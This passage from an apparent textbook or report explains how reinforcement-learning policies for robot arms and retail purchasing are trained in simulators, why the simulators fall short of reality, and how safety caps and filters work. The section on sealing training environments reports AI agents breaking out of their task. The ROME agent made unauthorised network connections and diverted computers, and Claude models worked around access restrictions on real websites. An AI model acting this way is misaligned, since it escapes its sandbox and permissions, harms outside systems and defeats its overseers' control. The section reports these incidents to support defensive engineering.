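Contact is harder to simulate because real materials deform under pressure, and two surfaces can stick, slip or separate from one moment to the next. Simulators commonly replace all this with a few points of contact and a stiff spring at each. If the engineers guess a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre for a motherboard and the real value is 100,000, pressing the gripper one millimetre into the board produces a force of 10 newtons in the simulator and 100 on the real board. Many simulators also simplify detailed shapes to save time, which is a serious problem if the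 task is to fit one shape into another.

The simulator also has to draw what the cameras would see and calculate what the force sensor would read. Many simulators add random noise of a fixed size, whereas real noise depends on the light, the surface, the temperature and the robot's movement. Colour images are particularly hard to reproduce. Aljalbout and colleagues note that depth images, which record the distance to each point, usually give a smaller gap between the simulator and reality.

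Delays are easy to leave out of a simulator. Most simulators treat a motor as producing the requested torque immediately, but a real motor lags, and so do the electronics and the network that carry the command. If the engineers miss a delay of 50 milliseconds, an arm moving at 20 centimetres a second travels an extra centimetre before it responds, which is much more than the width of the memory card's slot.

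The real robot may also have safety mechanisms that the simulator lacks, such as a virtual wall that stops the arm at the edge of its workspace. A policy trained without this wall may keep pushing against it. Engineers who plan to supervise a policy on the real robot should therefore train it with the same limits in the simulator.

### Measuring the simulation gap

A simple test is to record a real robot's movements, run the same commands through the simulator and compare the results. Over T steps, the average error is

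E = (1/T) × Σ ‖s_sim − s_real‖²

where s_sim and s_real are the simulated and real states at each step. The test needs no new actions on the real system, so it is safe and cheap. It covers only the situations in the recording, however. A simulator that matches a careful operator's movements may still be badly wrong about the hard pushes that an untrained policy tries.

Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish this mismatch from the performance gap, which is the difference between a policy's return in simulation and its return in reality. An inaccurate simulator can still produce a small performance gap if the policy tolerates the simulator's errors.

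A simulator's usefulness also depends on whether it ranks policies correctly. Suppose three versions of a robot arm's policy succeed in 70%, 80% and 90% of simulated attempts, but in only 40%, 50% and 60% of real ones. The simulator overstates each success rate by 30 percentage points but still identifies the best version. If the real rates were 60%, 50% and 40%, engineers who chose the version that did best in simulation would install the worst one. The correlation between simulated and real success rates is 1 in the first case and −1 in the second. Researchers use this correlation to judge whether improvements in simulation carry over to the real system, but calculating it requires real tests of several policies.

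### Randomising the simulator

Engineers can't measure every friction coefficient and delay exactly, so in domain randomisation they train the policy on many versions of the simulator. The program repeatedly draws new values for the uncertain parameters during training, and the policy has to do well across the whole range. Training maximises the average of J(π, ξ) over all the versions, where J(π, ξ) is the expected return of policy π in a simulator with parameter values ξ (xi). If the real robot behaves much like one of these versions, the policy has in effect already been trained on it.

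Seo and colleagues randomised the simulated robot's mass, the friction, the delay before each action and the settings of the joint controllers. They also pushed the robot every five to ten seconds, or every one to three seconds in a harder version. They found that more randomisation made the real robot steadier, whereas an earlier method for copying human movements had kept it to a minimum.

Randomisation helps only with errors within its range. Engineers can try a thousand values for a cable's friction, but if every simulation treats the cable as a rigid rod, none will behave like the real cable.

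Randomisation also has drawbacks. Seo and colleagues explain that it makes exploration harder and requires more experience, which had pushed humanoid training times back up to several hours before their faster method. The policy may also perform worse on the real machine than one trained for exactly that machine, because it has to work across all the randomised conditions.

For example, suppose it takes 30 newtons to seat the memory card in the real slot, and the motherboard cracks at 60. The engineers don't know the first figure, so they vary it between 20 and 45 newtons. A policy that always presses equally hard has to use 45 newtons to succeed every time, half as much again as the real slot needs. If the engineers widen the range to 70 newtons, no single force works in every version, because pressing hard enough for the stiffest slot would crack the board. With a large penalty for damage,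 the policy may learn to leave the stiffest slots alone. (These figures are invented too.)

A policy that can sense and remember can do better by pressing lightly, detecting that the card hasn't moved and pressing a little harder. Aljalbout and colleagues describe rapid motor adaptation, in which a second network learns to infer the properties of the robot and its surroundings, and the policy adjusts its actions to match. Engineers can also choose the range more carefully. Some start with a narrow one and widen it as the policy succeeds, while others use real recordings to estimate which values are plausible.

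### Walking, contact and soft objects

Walking is the clearest success of simulated training. Seo and colleagues ran their policies on two real humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1. They also trained policies to copy human movements, and a real G1 completed a dance lasting more than two minutes. *MuJoCo Playground* (2025), a free set of training tools, includes policies transferred from simulation to four-legged robots, robot hands and robot arms. Simulator-trained drones have also beaten human champions in races.

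Bohlinger and Peters tested their walking policies in simulated 20-second episodes with pushes and varied friction, and the robot fell in fewer than 1% of episodes. They haven't yet run these policies on a real G1, so the result doesn't show how often the real robot would fall.

Walking probably transfers well because it tolerates small errors. If a foot lands a centimetre from where the policy intended, the robot can correct its balance at the next command, a fiftieth of a second later. Each contact with the ground is brief, and many slightly different steps will keep the robot upright. Inserting a memory card tolerates much less error. The card has to enter the slot at the right angle, and the contact lasts until the card is in place, so an error in the simulated friction affects every command.

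Policies trained in simulation can transfer to real robots even when the task involves contact. Aljalbout and colleagues list assembly and handling objects with robot hands as examples, but they still count contact, deformation and variation in materials among the main unsolved problems. Moving the robot slowly helps because delays and errors in the simulated forces then have less effect.

Cloth and cables are also hard to simulate. Six numbers describe a rigid card's position and orientation, but a simulated towel might need 7,500, with three coordinates for each point in a 50 by 50 grid. Each point pulls on its neighbours, and the towel can fold over and rub against itself. A cable needs fewer points, but its behaviour depends on how it bends and twists, and perhaps on how someone previously coiled it. Engineers have to find values for all these properties. Even with a perfect simulator,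 the cameras would capture only the outer folds, so the policy would lack exact information about what the robot was holding.

A simulated success rate for folding a towel is therefore much weaker evidence about the real robot than one for walking. For either task, engineers need to run the same policy on hardware, and the number of trials limits what they learn. An arm that succeeds in all 50 attempts could still have a true failure rate of about 6%, or about 60 failures a day in a factory that fits 1,000 cards a day.

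### Simulator first, limited real practice after

Engineers usually compromise by training the policy in simulation first, so that its worst mistakes happen there, and then collecting a limited amount of data on the real system. They can use this data to correct the simulator or to continue training the policy.

To correct the simulator, engineers adjust its parameters until the simulated movements match the recorded ones. This fails if the simulator leaves out something important. For example, if it treats the arm's links as rigid, no friction setting will make them bend. In that case, engineers can train a neural network to predict the remaining differences and add its predictions to the simulator's. If the real arm always stops two millimetres short when it carries a load, the network can learn this without anyone knowing the cause. Like any network, it is reliable only near its training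 data.

The engineers then retrain the policy in the corrected simulator and test it again. Seo and colleagues describe several rounds of this as normal, so training speed matters. If a run takes 15 minutes, a team can fix a fault and test the new policy the same morning. Each new policy is partly trained, so its first test on the real system needs the same care as the last one's.

If training continues on the real system, the algorithm can mix real and simulated experience. Aljalbout and colleagues describe one method that gives simulated steps less weight where they differ from the real data. They also suggest limiting the robot's speed at first. For the memory card, the arm could learn in a simulator to approach the motherboard and practise only the last centimetre on the real machine, with a low limit on force.

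Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) present SOOPER in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, a method in which the simulator only has to produce a cautious policy, which need not perform especially well. The agent then explores on the real system, and the cautious policy takes over whenever the predicted harm would exceed a limit. They prove that the agent stays within the limit with high probability throughout learning.

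The proof depends on several assumptions, and one of them concerns the simulation gap directly. If f(s, a) is the state that really follows action a in state s, and f_sim(s, a) is the simulator's prediction, the engineers have to know a bound u such that

|f(s, a) − f_sim(s, a)| ≤ u(s, a)

The cautious policy must be safe for every real system within that bound. If the engineers set u too low, the policy may be unsafe. If they set it very high to be certain, there may be no policy that is safe in every case, or only one that hardly moves. To set u for a purchasing system, they would have to estimate how far real sales could differ from simulated ones, including in a year unlike any on record.

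### Practising on the machine from the start

For some robot tasks, engineers can reasonably skip the simulator. If the task is to insert a part into a slot, for example, training on the real slot means nobody has to model its friction and stiffness. This approach works only if the agent can learn from the small amount of experience that a real arm provides.

A robot arm can learn on the real system, at least on short tasks with some guidance. The arm that fits memory cards (HIL-SERL) did so with a person correcting it. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) replaced most of that person's work with a program that uses one recorded demonstration of each task. If the gripper strays more than two centimetres from the recorded path, the program steers it back. If the arm gets stuck, the program withdraws it to a safe point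 and replays part of the demonstration. This guidance switches off once the policy succeeds with little help.

After eight minutes of training, the arm inserted a USB plug in all 50 attempts and did the same with another kind of plug. After the same training time, an earlier method that started from 20 demonstrations but had no guidance succeeded 20 times with the USB plug and never with the other. The arm needed 25 to 35 minutes of training to hang up a clothes hanger, a spoon and a roll of correction tape, and again succeeded in 50 attempts out of 50. The guidance was off during all these tests. At ten commands a second, eight minutes is 4,800 steps, which the fast humanoid simulator would finish in less than a hundredth of a second.

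These results are for objects that stayed in the same place. Liu and colleagues also report good performance when positions varied somewhat, but a policy that has to work with many plugs, sockets and starting points needs more practice. A person still had to record the demonstration, choose the safe points and mark each attempt as a success or failure.

When researchers train on the real system, they often choose the tasks that are hardest to simulate. In *OHP-RL*, Mo, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to press a bell, push a ball and move a bag of sand, which changes shape as the gripper lifts it. The policy's first actions were nearly random, and a person stood ready to take control. Even pressing the bell needed care, because the arm could knock it over by approaching from the side.

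The cost of real practice grows with each task, while one simulator can serve many tasks. Suppose an engineer needs 160 hours to build a good simulator of an assembly bench, and real practice takes two supervised hours per task. The simulator saves labour only after 80 tasks, even if the policies it produces need no real practice. A laboratory with one plug to insert should probably use the real arm, but a company training robots for hundreds of workbenches has good reason to build the simulator.

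The argument doesn't extend to the purchasing system. No demonstration or clever algorithm will make a six-week delivery arrive in eight minutes.

### Sealing the training environment

Mistakes in a simulator are harmless only if the simulator can't affect real systems. Engineers often build a purchasing simulator by copying parts of the live ordering program. If the copy still holds the passwords for suppliers' systems, an exploratory order for 600 units could reach a real supplier. Similarly, if one program can control either a simulated robot arm or the real one, a wrong setting could send random commands to the real arm.

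The risk is greater for agents that write code and use websites, because they have many more ways to act outside the task. *Let It Flow* (2025), a report by an Alibaba-affiliated team, describes how a language-model agent called ROME behaved during reinforcement learning. The agent was supposed to work inside a sandbox, a closed environment for running its code. According to the report, it made unauthorised network connections and used some of the training computers for purposes unrelated to its task, without being asked to do either.

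The team learned of this through alerts from a firewall, the program that controls traffic between the training computers and other networks. At first they suspected a faulty setting or an intruder. Then they compared the times of the alerts with the training records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. The problem had not shown up in the training curves. An agent can earn normal rewards while it does something harmful elsewhere, so engineers need alarms that don't depend on the reward.

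Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude models took unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal work, such as submitting a form and working around restrictions on access to data. US government agencies ran some of the sites. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact, but it tightened its restrictions on live internet access across its internal evaluations. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the restrictions will remain until the company can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. Anthropic is also removing or repairing training environments that reward models for getting around restrictions on their tools.

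Telling an agent to stay inside the environment, or that the environment is closed, does not block its access to real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines an earlier set of incidents in which models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the environment connected. Engineers should block every outside connection by default, keep real passwords and payment details out of the environment, and test for outside access from within it before training starts. For the purchasing simulator, they can place a test order and check that no supplier receives it.

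## Building a purchasing simulator from past records

A retailer can test a new ordering rule on old records because how well an order turns out depends mostly on events outside the ordering system. Customers arrive, competitors change their prices and deliveries run late whether the system orders 100 units or 150. If these events are exogenous, meaning that the orders don't affect them, a program can combine last year's demand, prices and delivery times with new orders and calculate how much stock and money the retailer would have had.

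Engineers can use old purchasing records to work out the results of orders that were never placed, because they know how a warehouse works. Records of 100-unit orders contain no direct evidence about ordering 150, but if 130 customers wanted the product one week, an order for 150 would have supplied all of them and left 20 units over.

In *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management*, Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues (2025) describe how researchers at Amazon treat demand and purchase cost as exogenous, meaning that the agent's orders don't affect them. The selling price is also exogenous if the system isn't setting prices too. Stock is endogenous because the agent's orders change it. They also note that many studies train a policy for a single product on a large number of generated demand histories. A real retailer has only one history per product, so it trains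 a single policy on all its products, using each product's history as one run of the simulator.

### Three weeks by hand

Madeka and colleagues built their simulator on a short calculation that it repeats for every product and week:

S_t = I_{t−1} + deliveries in week t

I_t = max(S_t − D_t, 0)

R_t = p_t × min(D_t, S_t) − c_t × a_t

S_t is the stock at the start of week t, after deliveries, and I_t is what remains at the end. D_t is demand, the number of units customers want. R_t is the week's reward, p_t the selling price, c_t the cost per unit and a_t the number of units ordered. The "max" stops stock from falling below zero.

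In this example, the product that costs $12 and sells for $20 now arrives one week after it is ordered, and stock starts at 100 units. The table compares the buyer's actual orders with a rule that always orders enough to bring stock plus new orders up to 200 units. All the figures are invented.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | 80 | 120 | 60 |
| Buyer: stock at start | 100 | 80 | 100 |
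| Buyer: units ordered | 60 | 100 | 50 |
| Buyer: reward | $880 | $400 | $600 |
| New rule: stock at start | 100 | 120 | 80 |
| New rule: units ordered | 100 | 80 | 120 |
| New rule: reward | $400 | $1,440 | −$240 |

In week 1, 80 units sell and 20 are left under both the buyer's orders and the new rule. Under the new rule, an order for 100 then arrives, so week 2 starts with 120 units, which sell for a total of $2,400. Ordering 80 more costs $960, which leaves $1,440. The buyer had only 80 units that week and turned away 40 customers.

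Over the three weeks, the new rule earns $1,600 in rewards and the buyer earns $1,880, but the new rule ends with 140 units on the shelf or on their way, against the buyer's 90. If those units are worth their cost of $12 each, the total is $3,280 for the new rule and $2,960 for the buyer. The $320 difference is the $8 margin on the new rule's 40 extra sales.

Engineers have to decide what leftover stock is worth when the replay stops. If it counts for nothing, the agent learns to order cautiously, and if the simulator buys it back at a high price, the agent learns to order too much. Madeka and colleagues tried several values and found no substantial difference.

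The same arithmetic can train a policy. In the buyer's record, one more unit ordered in week 1 would have cost $12 and sold for $20 in week 2, adding $8 to the return. A computer can trace such effects back through every week to each adjustable number in the policy's network, then change the numbers in the direction that raises the return. Madeka and colleagues call this method DirectBackprop. It doesn't need a second network to estimate the value of each order, so it avoids the inflated estimates that such networks produce for untried actions, but the policy can still exploit errors in the simulator.

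The policies were trained on 104 weeks of records and tested on 19 later weeks. On a scale where a planner with perfect knowledge of the future scores 100, DirectBackprop scored 79 in one set of tests. A standard textbook rule that weighs unsold stock against missed sales scored 65, and an improved version of that rule scored 74. Two widely used reinforcement learning algorithms scored about 71, so reinforcement learning did not automatically beat a good conventional rule.

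### How many policies the records can test

A policy may do well in a replay by luck, especially if engineers try many policies and keep the best. Madeka and colleagues prove a limit on this error. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy on a fixed list satisfies

|J − Ĵ| ≤ T × (R_max − R_min) × √(log(2|Θ|/δ) / (2|A|))

J is the policy's true expected return per product over T weeks, and Ĵ is the average return in the replay. R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest possible weekly rewards, |Θ| is the number of policies on the list, |A| is the number of products, and δ (delta) is the accepted chance that the limit fails.

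The proof first uses a standard inequality to bound the chance that a single policy's average over many independent products is far from its true value. Multiplying this bound by the number of policies bounds the chance that any policy's average is far off. Setting the result equal to δ and solving for the error gives the formula.

With 80,000 products, 1,000 policies and δ = 0.05, the square root is √(10.6/160,000), or about 0.008, so the error is at most about 0.8% of the reward range per week. Testing a million policies raises this limit only to about 1.0%, because it depends on the logarithm of the number of policies.

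The result would be very different if each order changed how customers behaved afterwards. With two possible order sizes a week, there are 2^T sequences of orders over T weeks, or about 67 million for half a year, and we could learn little about the others from a record of one. Madeka and colleagues note that the amount of data needed in this general case can grow with the number of policies or with 2^T, whichever is smaller. Evaluating 1,000 policies could therefore require a separate live trial for each.

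The 0.8% figure is less reassuring in dollars. Suppose a product's weekly reward can range from a $10,000 loss to a $10,000 gain. Then 0.8% of the range is about $160, a fifth of the $800 margin on a product that sells 100 units a week. Retailers tend to have a wide range of rewards. Madeka, Foster and Kakade note in their slides on the Amazon work, *Reinforcement Learning for Supply Chains*, that a few products bring in most of the reward.

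The theorem also assumes that products are independent, but a port strike or a recession would affect many of them at once. If 80,000 products carried only as much independent information as 800, the error limit would be ten times larger, or about 8%.

Finally, the theorem covers a finite list of policies. A neural network with a million 32-bit parameters has so many possible versions that the error bound is more than ten times the entire reward range. The guarantee is useful for a short list of finished policies that engineers test on records kept out of training.

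### Whether the agent needs to explore

Replay reduces the need to explore on the real system, and recent theory suggests that it removes that need entirely in some purchasing problems. In *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?*, Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied agents that never explore. After each episode, the agent updates its estimate of how demand behaves and then follows the policy that looks best.

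They measured regret, the total reward an agent loses compared with the best possible policy. For problems with a finite number of situations, they prove that regret grows no faster than

H² × |Ξ| × √K

apart from logarithmic factors. H is the number of steps in an episode, |Ξ| (xi) is the number of possible exogenous conditions, such as demand levels, and K is the number of episodes. Total regret grows with √K, so the average loss per episode halves whenever the number of episodes quadruples. The number of possible stock levels and order sizes doesn't appear in the limit at all, so the millions of possible combinations of outstanding orders don't raise it.

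In the experiments, agents of this kind lost less than agents that deliberately favoured uncertain actions. The experiments were small, though. One had five stock levels, five exogenous conditions and three actions.

The result depends on the agent knowing how stock changes and how to calculate the reward. Liang and colleagues prove that without either piece of knowledge, for any agent that never explores, there is some problem on which its losses grow in proportion to time. For example, an agent choosing between two suppliers may never order from the second again if that supplier's first delivery is late by chance, and so never find out that the second is usually faster.

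The agent also has to observe the exogenous conditions, but sales don't show the full demand when stock runs out. If a purchasing agent stocks 50 units every week and sells all 50, it learns only that demand was at least 50. Wan, Sinclair and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Exogenous Structure for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how much hidden conditions increase regret. The lowest achievable regret grows with H√(rK) when the agent observes the conditions and with Hr√K when it doesn't. H is the number of steps in an episode, K is the number of episodes, and r is the effective dimension, a measure of how many separate exogenous influences matter. If r is 25, hidden conditions multiply the regret by five, and the agent needs about 25 times as many episodes to reach the same average loss.

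Wan and colleagues also prove that almost any reinforcement learning problem with a finite number of states and actions can be rewritten as an exogenous one, so calling a problem exogenous guarantees little by itself. The savings are large only when there are few outside influences.

Given these results, a retailer with good demand data has little reason to place random orders for 600 units. Stocking somewhat more than usual may still be worthwhile if a product often sells out, because the retailer can then see how many customers were leaving empty-handed.

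### Demand hidden by empty shelves

Past records contain sales, which equal demand or stock, whichever is smaller. In week 2 of the worked example, 120 customers wanted the product but the buyer had only 80 units, so the record contains 80 sales. If the simulator treats those 80 sales as the demand, the new rule's extra stock goes unsold in the simulation. The rule's total, including leftover stock, then falls from $3,280 to $2,960, the same as the buyer's.

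A policy trained on such records would learn to order too little. If the retailer then used it, shelves would empty more often, the new records would miss more demand, and the next policy trained on them could order even less.

Madeka and colleagues repair the records with page views. Online shoppers often look at a product's page even when it is out of stock, so the estimated demand is

demand = recorded sales + C × views while out of stock

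where C is the share of views that normally lead to a sale. Suppose 800 people viewed the page after the last unit had gone, and one view in 20 normally leads to a sale. The estimate is then 80 + 0.05 × 800 = 120.

The repair assumes that views of an unavailable product would have led to sales at the usual rate. The resulting estimate could be too high if some shoppers check the page repeatedly while they wait, or too low if others never reach the page because the shop's search results list unavailable products last. A physical shop has no page views, so it has to estimate the missing demand from other information, such as how fast the product was selling before it ran out.

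A second theorem shows how errors in these repairs carry over to the backtest:

|J − J̃| ≤ T × (R_max − R_min) × (ε + √(log(2|Θ|/δ) / (2|A|)))

J̃ is the return in the repaired replay, and ε is the average error in the forecast of the missing values. If ε is 0.05, the forecast misjudges the chance of any event by at most five percentage points, averaged over products. With 80,000 products and 1,000 policies, the limit then rises from 0.8% to 5.8% of the reward range. Adding more products of the same kind shrinks the square-root term but not ε, so it can't fix a biased demand forecast.

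Alibaba also trained its purchasing system on inferred demand, and *DeepStock* (2026) treats the system's release as a test of whether that training works with real demand.

### Late, short and split deliveries

The records also don't show how long delivery would have taken in weeks when the old buyer didn't order. Madeka and colleagues filled these gaps by forecasting a range of likely delivery times and drawing from it at random. Their simulator assumed that suppliers always sent the full order in one shipment.

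Real suppliers often don't. Andaz, Eisenach and colleagues (2024), in *Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics*, describe orders that arrive in several shipments, weeks apart, and orders that suppliers fill only in part. They represent the amount that arrives j weeks after an order as

o_{t,j} = min(U_t, a_t) × ρ_{t,j}

U_t is the most the supplier can send, a_t is the order, and ρ_{t,j} (rho) is the share of the units sent that arrives after j weeks. Suppose the retailer orders 100 units, but the supplier can send only 75. If 60% of those arrive after two weeks and the rest after four, the warehouse receives 45 units and then 30. The simulator with single, complete deliveries would have added all 100 units to the warehouse at once.

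An ordering program may also change the quantity before the order reaches the supplier, for example by rounding up to full cases or to a minimum order. The warehouse can then receive more than the quantity the policy chose.

The supplier's limit is hard to recover from records. If the retailer ordered 50 units and received 50, the supplier might have had 50 or 5,000. Andaz and colleagues therefore trained a neural network on purchase orders for 250,000 products to predict deliveries directly from the order size and the product's history.

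The network was tested on 100,000 orders from the following year. When it gave an order a 50% to 60% chance of arriving in full by a certain date, the order did so 53% of the time. Its predictions of quantity were less accurate. For each extra unit it predicted, about 1.06 to 1.15 units arrived, depending on how many weeks had passed. A simulator built on it would therefore tend to understate deliveries.

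### Amazon's field trials

Amazon tested the first version of its policy on 10,000 products for 26 weeks. It randomly assigned some products to the new policy and kept the others on its existing ordering system. According to Madeka and colleagues, the new policy reduced stock by 12%, give or take 6 percentage points, with no statistically significant change in revenue.

Andaz and colleagues report a somewhat different reduction for the same trial, 15.2%, which is within the earlier margin of error. They add that the policy ordered 31.1% more units than the existing system. They then tested a policy trained on the learned delivery model in two more trials, each lasting several months and covering thousands of products.

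| Change compared with existing system | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries in training | Full, in one shipment | Learned model | Learned model |
| Reward | No clear change | +3.5% | +2.7% |
| Stock held | −15.2% | +11.1% | +3.3% |
| Units ordered | +31.1% | −7.2% | No clear change |
| Sales | No clear change | +3.4% | +1.8% |

In the first trial, the policy ordered far more, held less stock and sold about the same. Partial deliveries would explain this apparent contradiction, because extra units that suppliers never sent could not add to stock or sales. The policy had trained in a simulator where every order arrived in full, so a short delivery would have left less stock than the same order did in the simulator, leading the policy to order again.

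The first trial was still useful to the retailer, because it tied up less money in stock without a clear loss of revenue. But it did not produce the higher reward the simulator had predicted. Madeka and colleagues had warned of this problem in their report. If real suppliers send less than the simulator assumes, a policy that always buys more may do better in practice simply because it holds extra stock, so the simulator can rank policies wrongly. They recommended continually checking the simulator against real results.

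Andaz and colleagues measured the effect of the delivery model by testing both policies in the simulator with learned deliveries. The policy trained on full, single deliveries earned 9.6% more than a textbook ordering rule, while the one trained on learned deliveries earned 17.8% more. They acknowledge that a policy is likely to do best in the simulator it was trained in. But if real deliveries behave like the learned ones, training on full, single deliveries could lose nearly half of the possible improvement.

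The policy's improvements in real trials, 3.5% and 2.7%, were at most a fifth of the 17.8% it achieved in simulation. The trials covered a different period and compared the policy with Amazon's own ordering system, so the difference is only a rough measure of the simulation gap. A retailer that had budgeted for the simulated gain would still have fallen far short of it.

Andaz and colleagues also replayed the first trial's data in both simulators and plotted the predicted changes in stock beside the real one. They report that the real change fell within the confidence interval of the simulator with learned deliveries, and conclude that this simulator captures what happens to stock. The test covered only stock levels in one trial. A wide interval is easy to fall within, so the result is better evidence that the simulator isn't badly wrong than that it is precise.

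The third trial also tested the simulator. The researchers used it to choose a policy they expected to hold about as much stock as the existing system, and the policy held 3.3% more. They also compared the accuracy of delivery forecasts under the new and old policies. The difference was statistically clear in only one of ten groups of arrival-time forecasts, which could easily be chance. But the two policies ordered similar amounts, so this was a fairly easy test, and the forecasts might be less accurate for a policy that orders 31% more.

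### When orders change the conditions

Replaying past records becomes unreliable when the agent's orders affect the conditions the simulator copies from them. *Reinforcement Learning for Supply Chains* lists this problem among the remaining difficulties at Amazon.

Large orders can strain suppliers. The delivery model of Andaz and colleagues predicts nearly complete deliveries of some products at any order size, but for others it predicts that the share delivered falls as the order grows. The simulator can include this effect within the range of past orders, but it is less able to predict what happens if an order for 600 units empties the supplier's warehouse and leaves nothing for the following month. The cost per unit can also depend on order size, because suppliers give bulk discounts.

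Prices are exogenous at Amazon mainly because it matches its competitors' prices. But if a retailer cuts the price of coats when it has too many, the price depends on earlier orders. A replay that keeps last year's full price would undervalue the surplus because it leaves out the extra customers a sale attracts.

Empty shelves can also affect later demand. Madeka and colleagues treat every missed sale as lost, citing surveys in which only 15% to 23% of customers were willing to delay a purchase when a product was out of stock. The assumption is reasonable for most shoppers, but if a retailer orders too little this week, the customers who are willing to wait add to next week's demand.

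The location of stock matters even when the total doesn't change. Savorgnan, Ghai and colleagues (2025), in *Outbound Modeling for Inventory Management*, give the example of a retailer with ten units in New York and none in Los Angeles. Four customers in Los Angeles place orders, so the retailer ships four units across the country at high cost and has six left in New York. With five units in each city, it would have shipped the four locally and had five left in New York and one in Los Angeles. If the retailer always kept its stock in New York, its records contain only the first outcome.

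Local stock also lets the website promise faster delivery, which makes a visitor more likely to buy, so demand at that level is no longer exogenous. Savorgnan and colleagues correct for this by modeling each visitor as having a fixed random number between 0 and 1. The visitor buys if that number is below the purchase rate for the delivery promise shown. Suppose 30% of visitors buy with two-day delivery and 40% with one-day delivery. A visitor who bought with the slower promise has a number below 0.3 and would also buy with the faster one. A visitor who didn't buy with the slower promise has a number between 0.3 and 1, so the chance of buying with the faster one is 0.1/0.7, or about 14%. The simulator can then replay each visit with a new promise while staying consistent with what the visitor did.

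Products also affect each other's shipping costs. Amazon saves money by packing several items in one box, so the cost of shipping a kettle depends on whether the toaster in the same order is in the same warehouse. Amazon's order-fulfilment software could calculate these costs, but it is too slow and expensive to run billions of times in training. In *When Interpretability Meets Efficiency*, Lu, Lin and colleagues describe the same difficulty with detailed supply-chain simulators and replace parts of them with faster learned approximations.

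Savorgnan and colleagues trained a network to imitate the fulfilment software. The network predicted regional shipments much better than a rule that always ships from the nearest warehouse with stock, but so far they have shown this only for stock patterns like those in past records. They propose testing it on unfamiliar patterns by replaying individual page visits through the real software. This replay is practical for an occasional check but not for training.

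Products are also linked because they share warehouse space. An order for coats may fit by itself but not alongside everything else the policy orders that week. Old records offer little help in planning for this, because a retailer has only one history of how much space was available. *Neural Coordination and Capacity Control for Inventory Management* (2024) therefore tests policies against many plausible histories of available space, drawn at random.

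Liu, Liu and Eisenach, in *Deep RL Dual Sourcing Inventory Management with Supply and Capacity Risk Awareness*, handle shared space by charging each product an internal rent:

reward with rent = R_t − λ_t × v × I_t

Here v is the volume of one unit, I_t is the number of units in stock and λ_t (lambda) is the rent per unit of volume. When space is short, the rent rises and bulky, slow-selling products become less attractive to order. The policy can still decide about each product separately. A second network forecasts the rent needed to keep total stock within the limit.

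The test used 100 randomly drawn histories of storage limits. Without rent, stock exceeded the limit by more than 10% in 35.8% of weeks. With the forecast rent, this fell to 9.1% of weeks, and the reward fell by only 0.3%. Many of the limits were much tighter than a real retailer would face, so the 35.8% and 9.1% figures probably overstate how often a real warehouse would overflow. Even so, stock can still exceed the limit, because the rent only discourages overfilling.

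Exogeneity also depends on how many decisions the policy controls. Madeka, Foster and Kakade compare replay with planning routes for cars. Sending one car down a different street hardly changes the traffic, so yesterday's traffic data can show how long the trip would have taken. Rerouting a whole fleet could cause a traffic jam that isn't in the data. Similarly, a policy that orders an extra 50 units of one product probably has no effect on suppliers or warehouse space, but ordering 50% more of every product could affect both. A successful trial on a few thousand products is therefore weaker evidence that the policy would work if it controlled all of them.

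## Setting limits the learning policy cannot cross

A separate program can check each action the policy chooses before the arm moves or the order goes out. Training doesn't change this program, so it still blocks pushes hard enough to cause damage if the policy stops avoiding them. The simplest limits are fixed numbers. Limits that depend on the situation leave the agent more freedom but require engineers to know more in advance.

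### Fixed caps

Engineers can cap a robot arm's force and speed and keep the gripper inside a fixed workspace. Suppose, as before, that seating a memory card takes 30 newtons and the motherboard cracks at 60. On an arm with a spring-like controller, such as the one in HIL-SERL, engineers can cap the force by limiting how far the commanded position can be from the gripper's actual position. With a stiffness of 5,000 newtons per metre, a maximum distance of 10 millimetres limits a steady push to 50 newtons. A fast-moving arm can still hit harder than that, so it needs a speed cap too.

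In purchasing, a cap can apply to each order or to total spending. The invented retailer's policy ordered an average of 250 units for each of 10,000 items when the retailer needed only 100 of each. A cap of 300 units per order would have let most of these orders through. The weekly bill should have been $8 million, and capping it at $10 million would have cut the surplus over six weeks from $72 million to about $12 million.

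Sometimes no single cap is both safe in every situation the agent will meet and loose enough to let it work. Before Christmas, the same retailer might need $16 million of stock a week, and the spending cap would leave its shelves empty. A push of 50 newtons is safe for the motherboard but perhaps not for someone's finger.

### Filters that correct an action

A filter takes the current situation into account and replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. It solves a small problem at every step:

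minimise ‖a − a_policy‖² subject to g(s, a) ≤ 0

Here a_policy is the action the policy chose, a is the action the arm will carry out, and g(s, a) is above zero if taking action a in state s would break the limit. If the gripper is 8 millimetres above the motherboard's components and must stay at least 2 millimetres above them, the filter changes a command to move 12 millimetres down and 3 sideways to 6 down and 3 sideways. The arm still makes progress, which it wouldn't if the filter refused the command. Similarly, if a warehouse has room for 400 more units after all outstanding deliveries, a filter can cut an order for 600 to 400.

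The engineers have to specify which states are unsafe and predict what each action will do, often more than one step ahead. An arm moving at 0.5 metres per second that can decelerate at 2 metres per second squared needs more than 6 centimetres to stop. If the filter reacts only when the gripper is 2 centimetres from an obstacle, the arm will hit it. The filter therefore has to treat a state as unsafe if the arm is moving too fast to stop before it reaches an obstacle.

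*Trial without Error* showed how penalties alone can fail, and some evidence suggests that correcting the agent's actions works better. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) describes a cooling system that first learned to imitate an existing controller and then had a program correct its actions. This combination led to far fewer temperature violations than adjusting the reward did, though some of the improvement may have come from the imitation.

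### Fallback policies

Sometimes no single correction is enough, and a cautious, trusted rule, called the fallback policy, has to take over for a while. The robot arm's fallback could lift the gripper slowly and stop. The retailer's could be a base-stock rule, which orders enough to restore stock to a set level.

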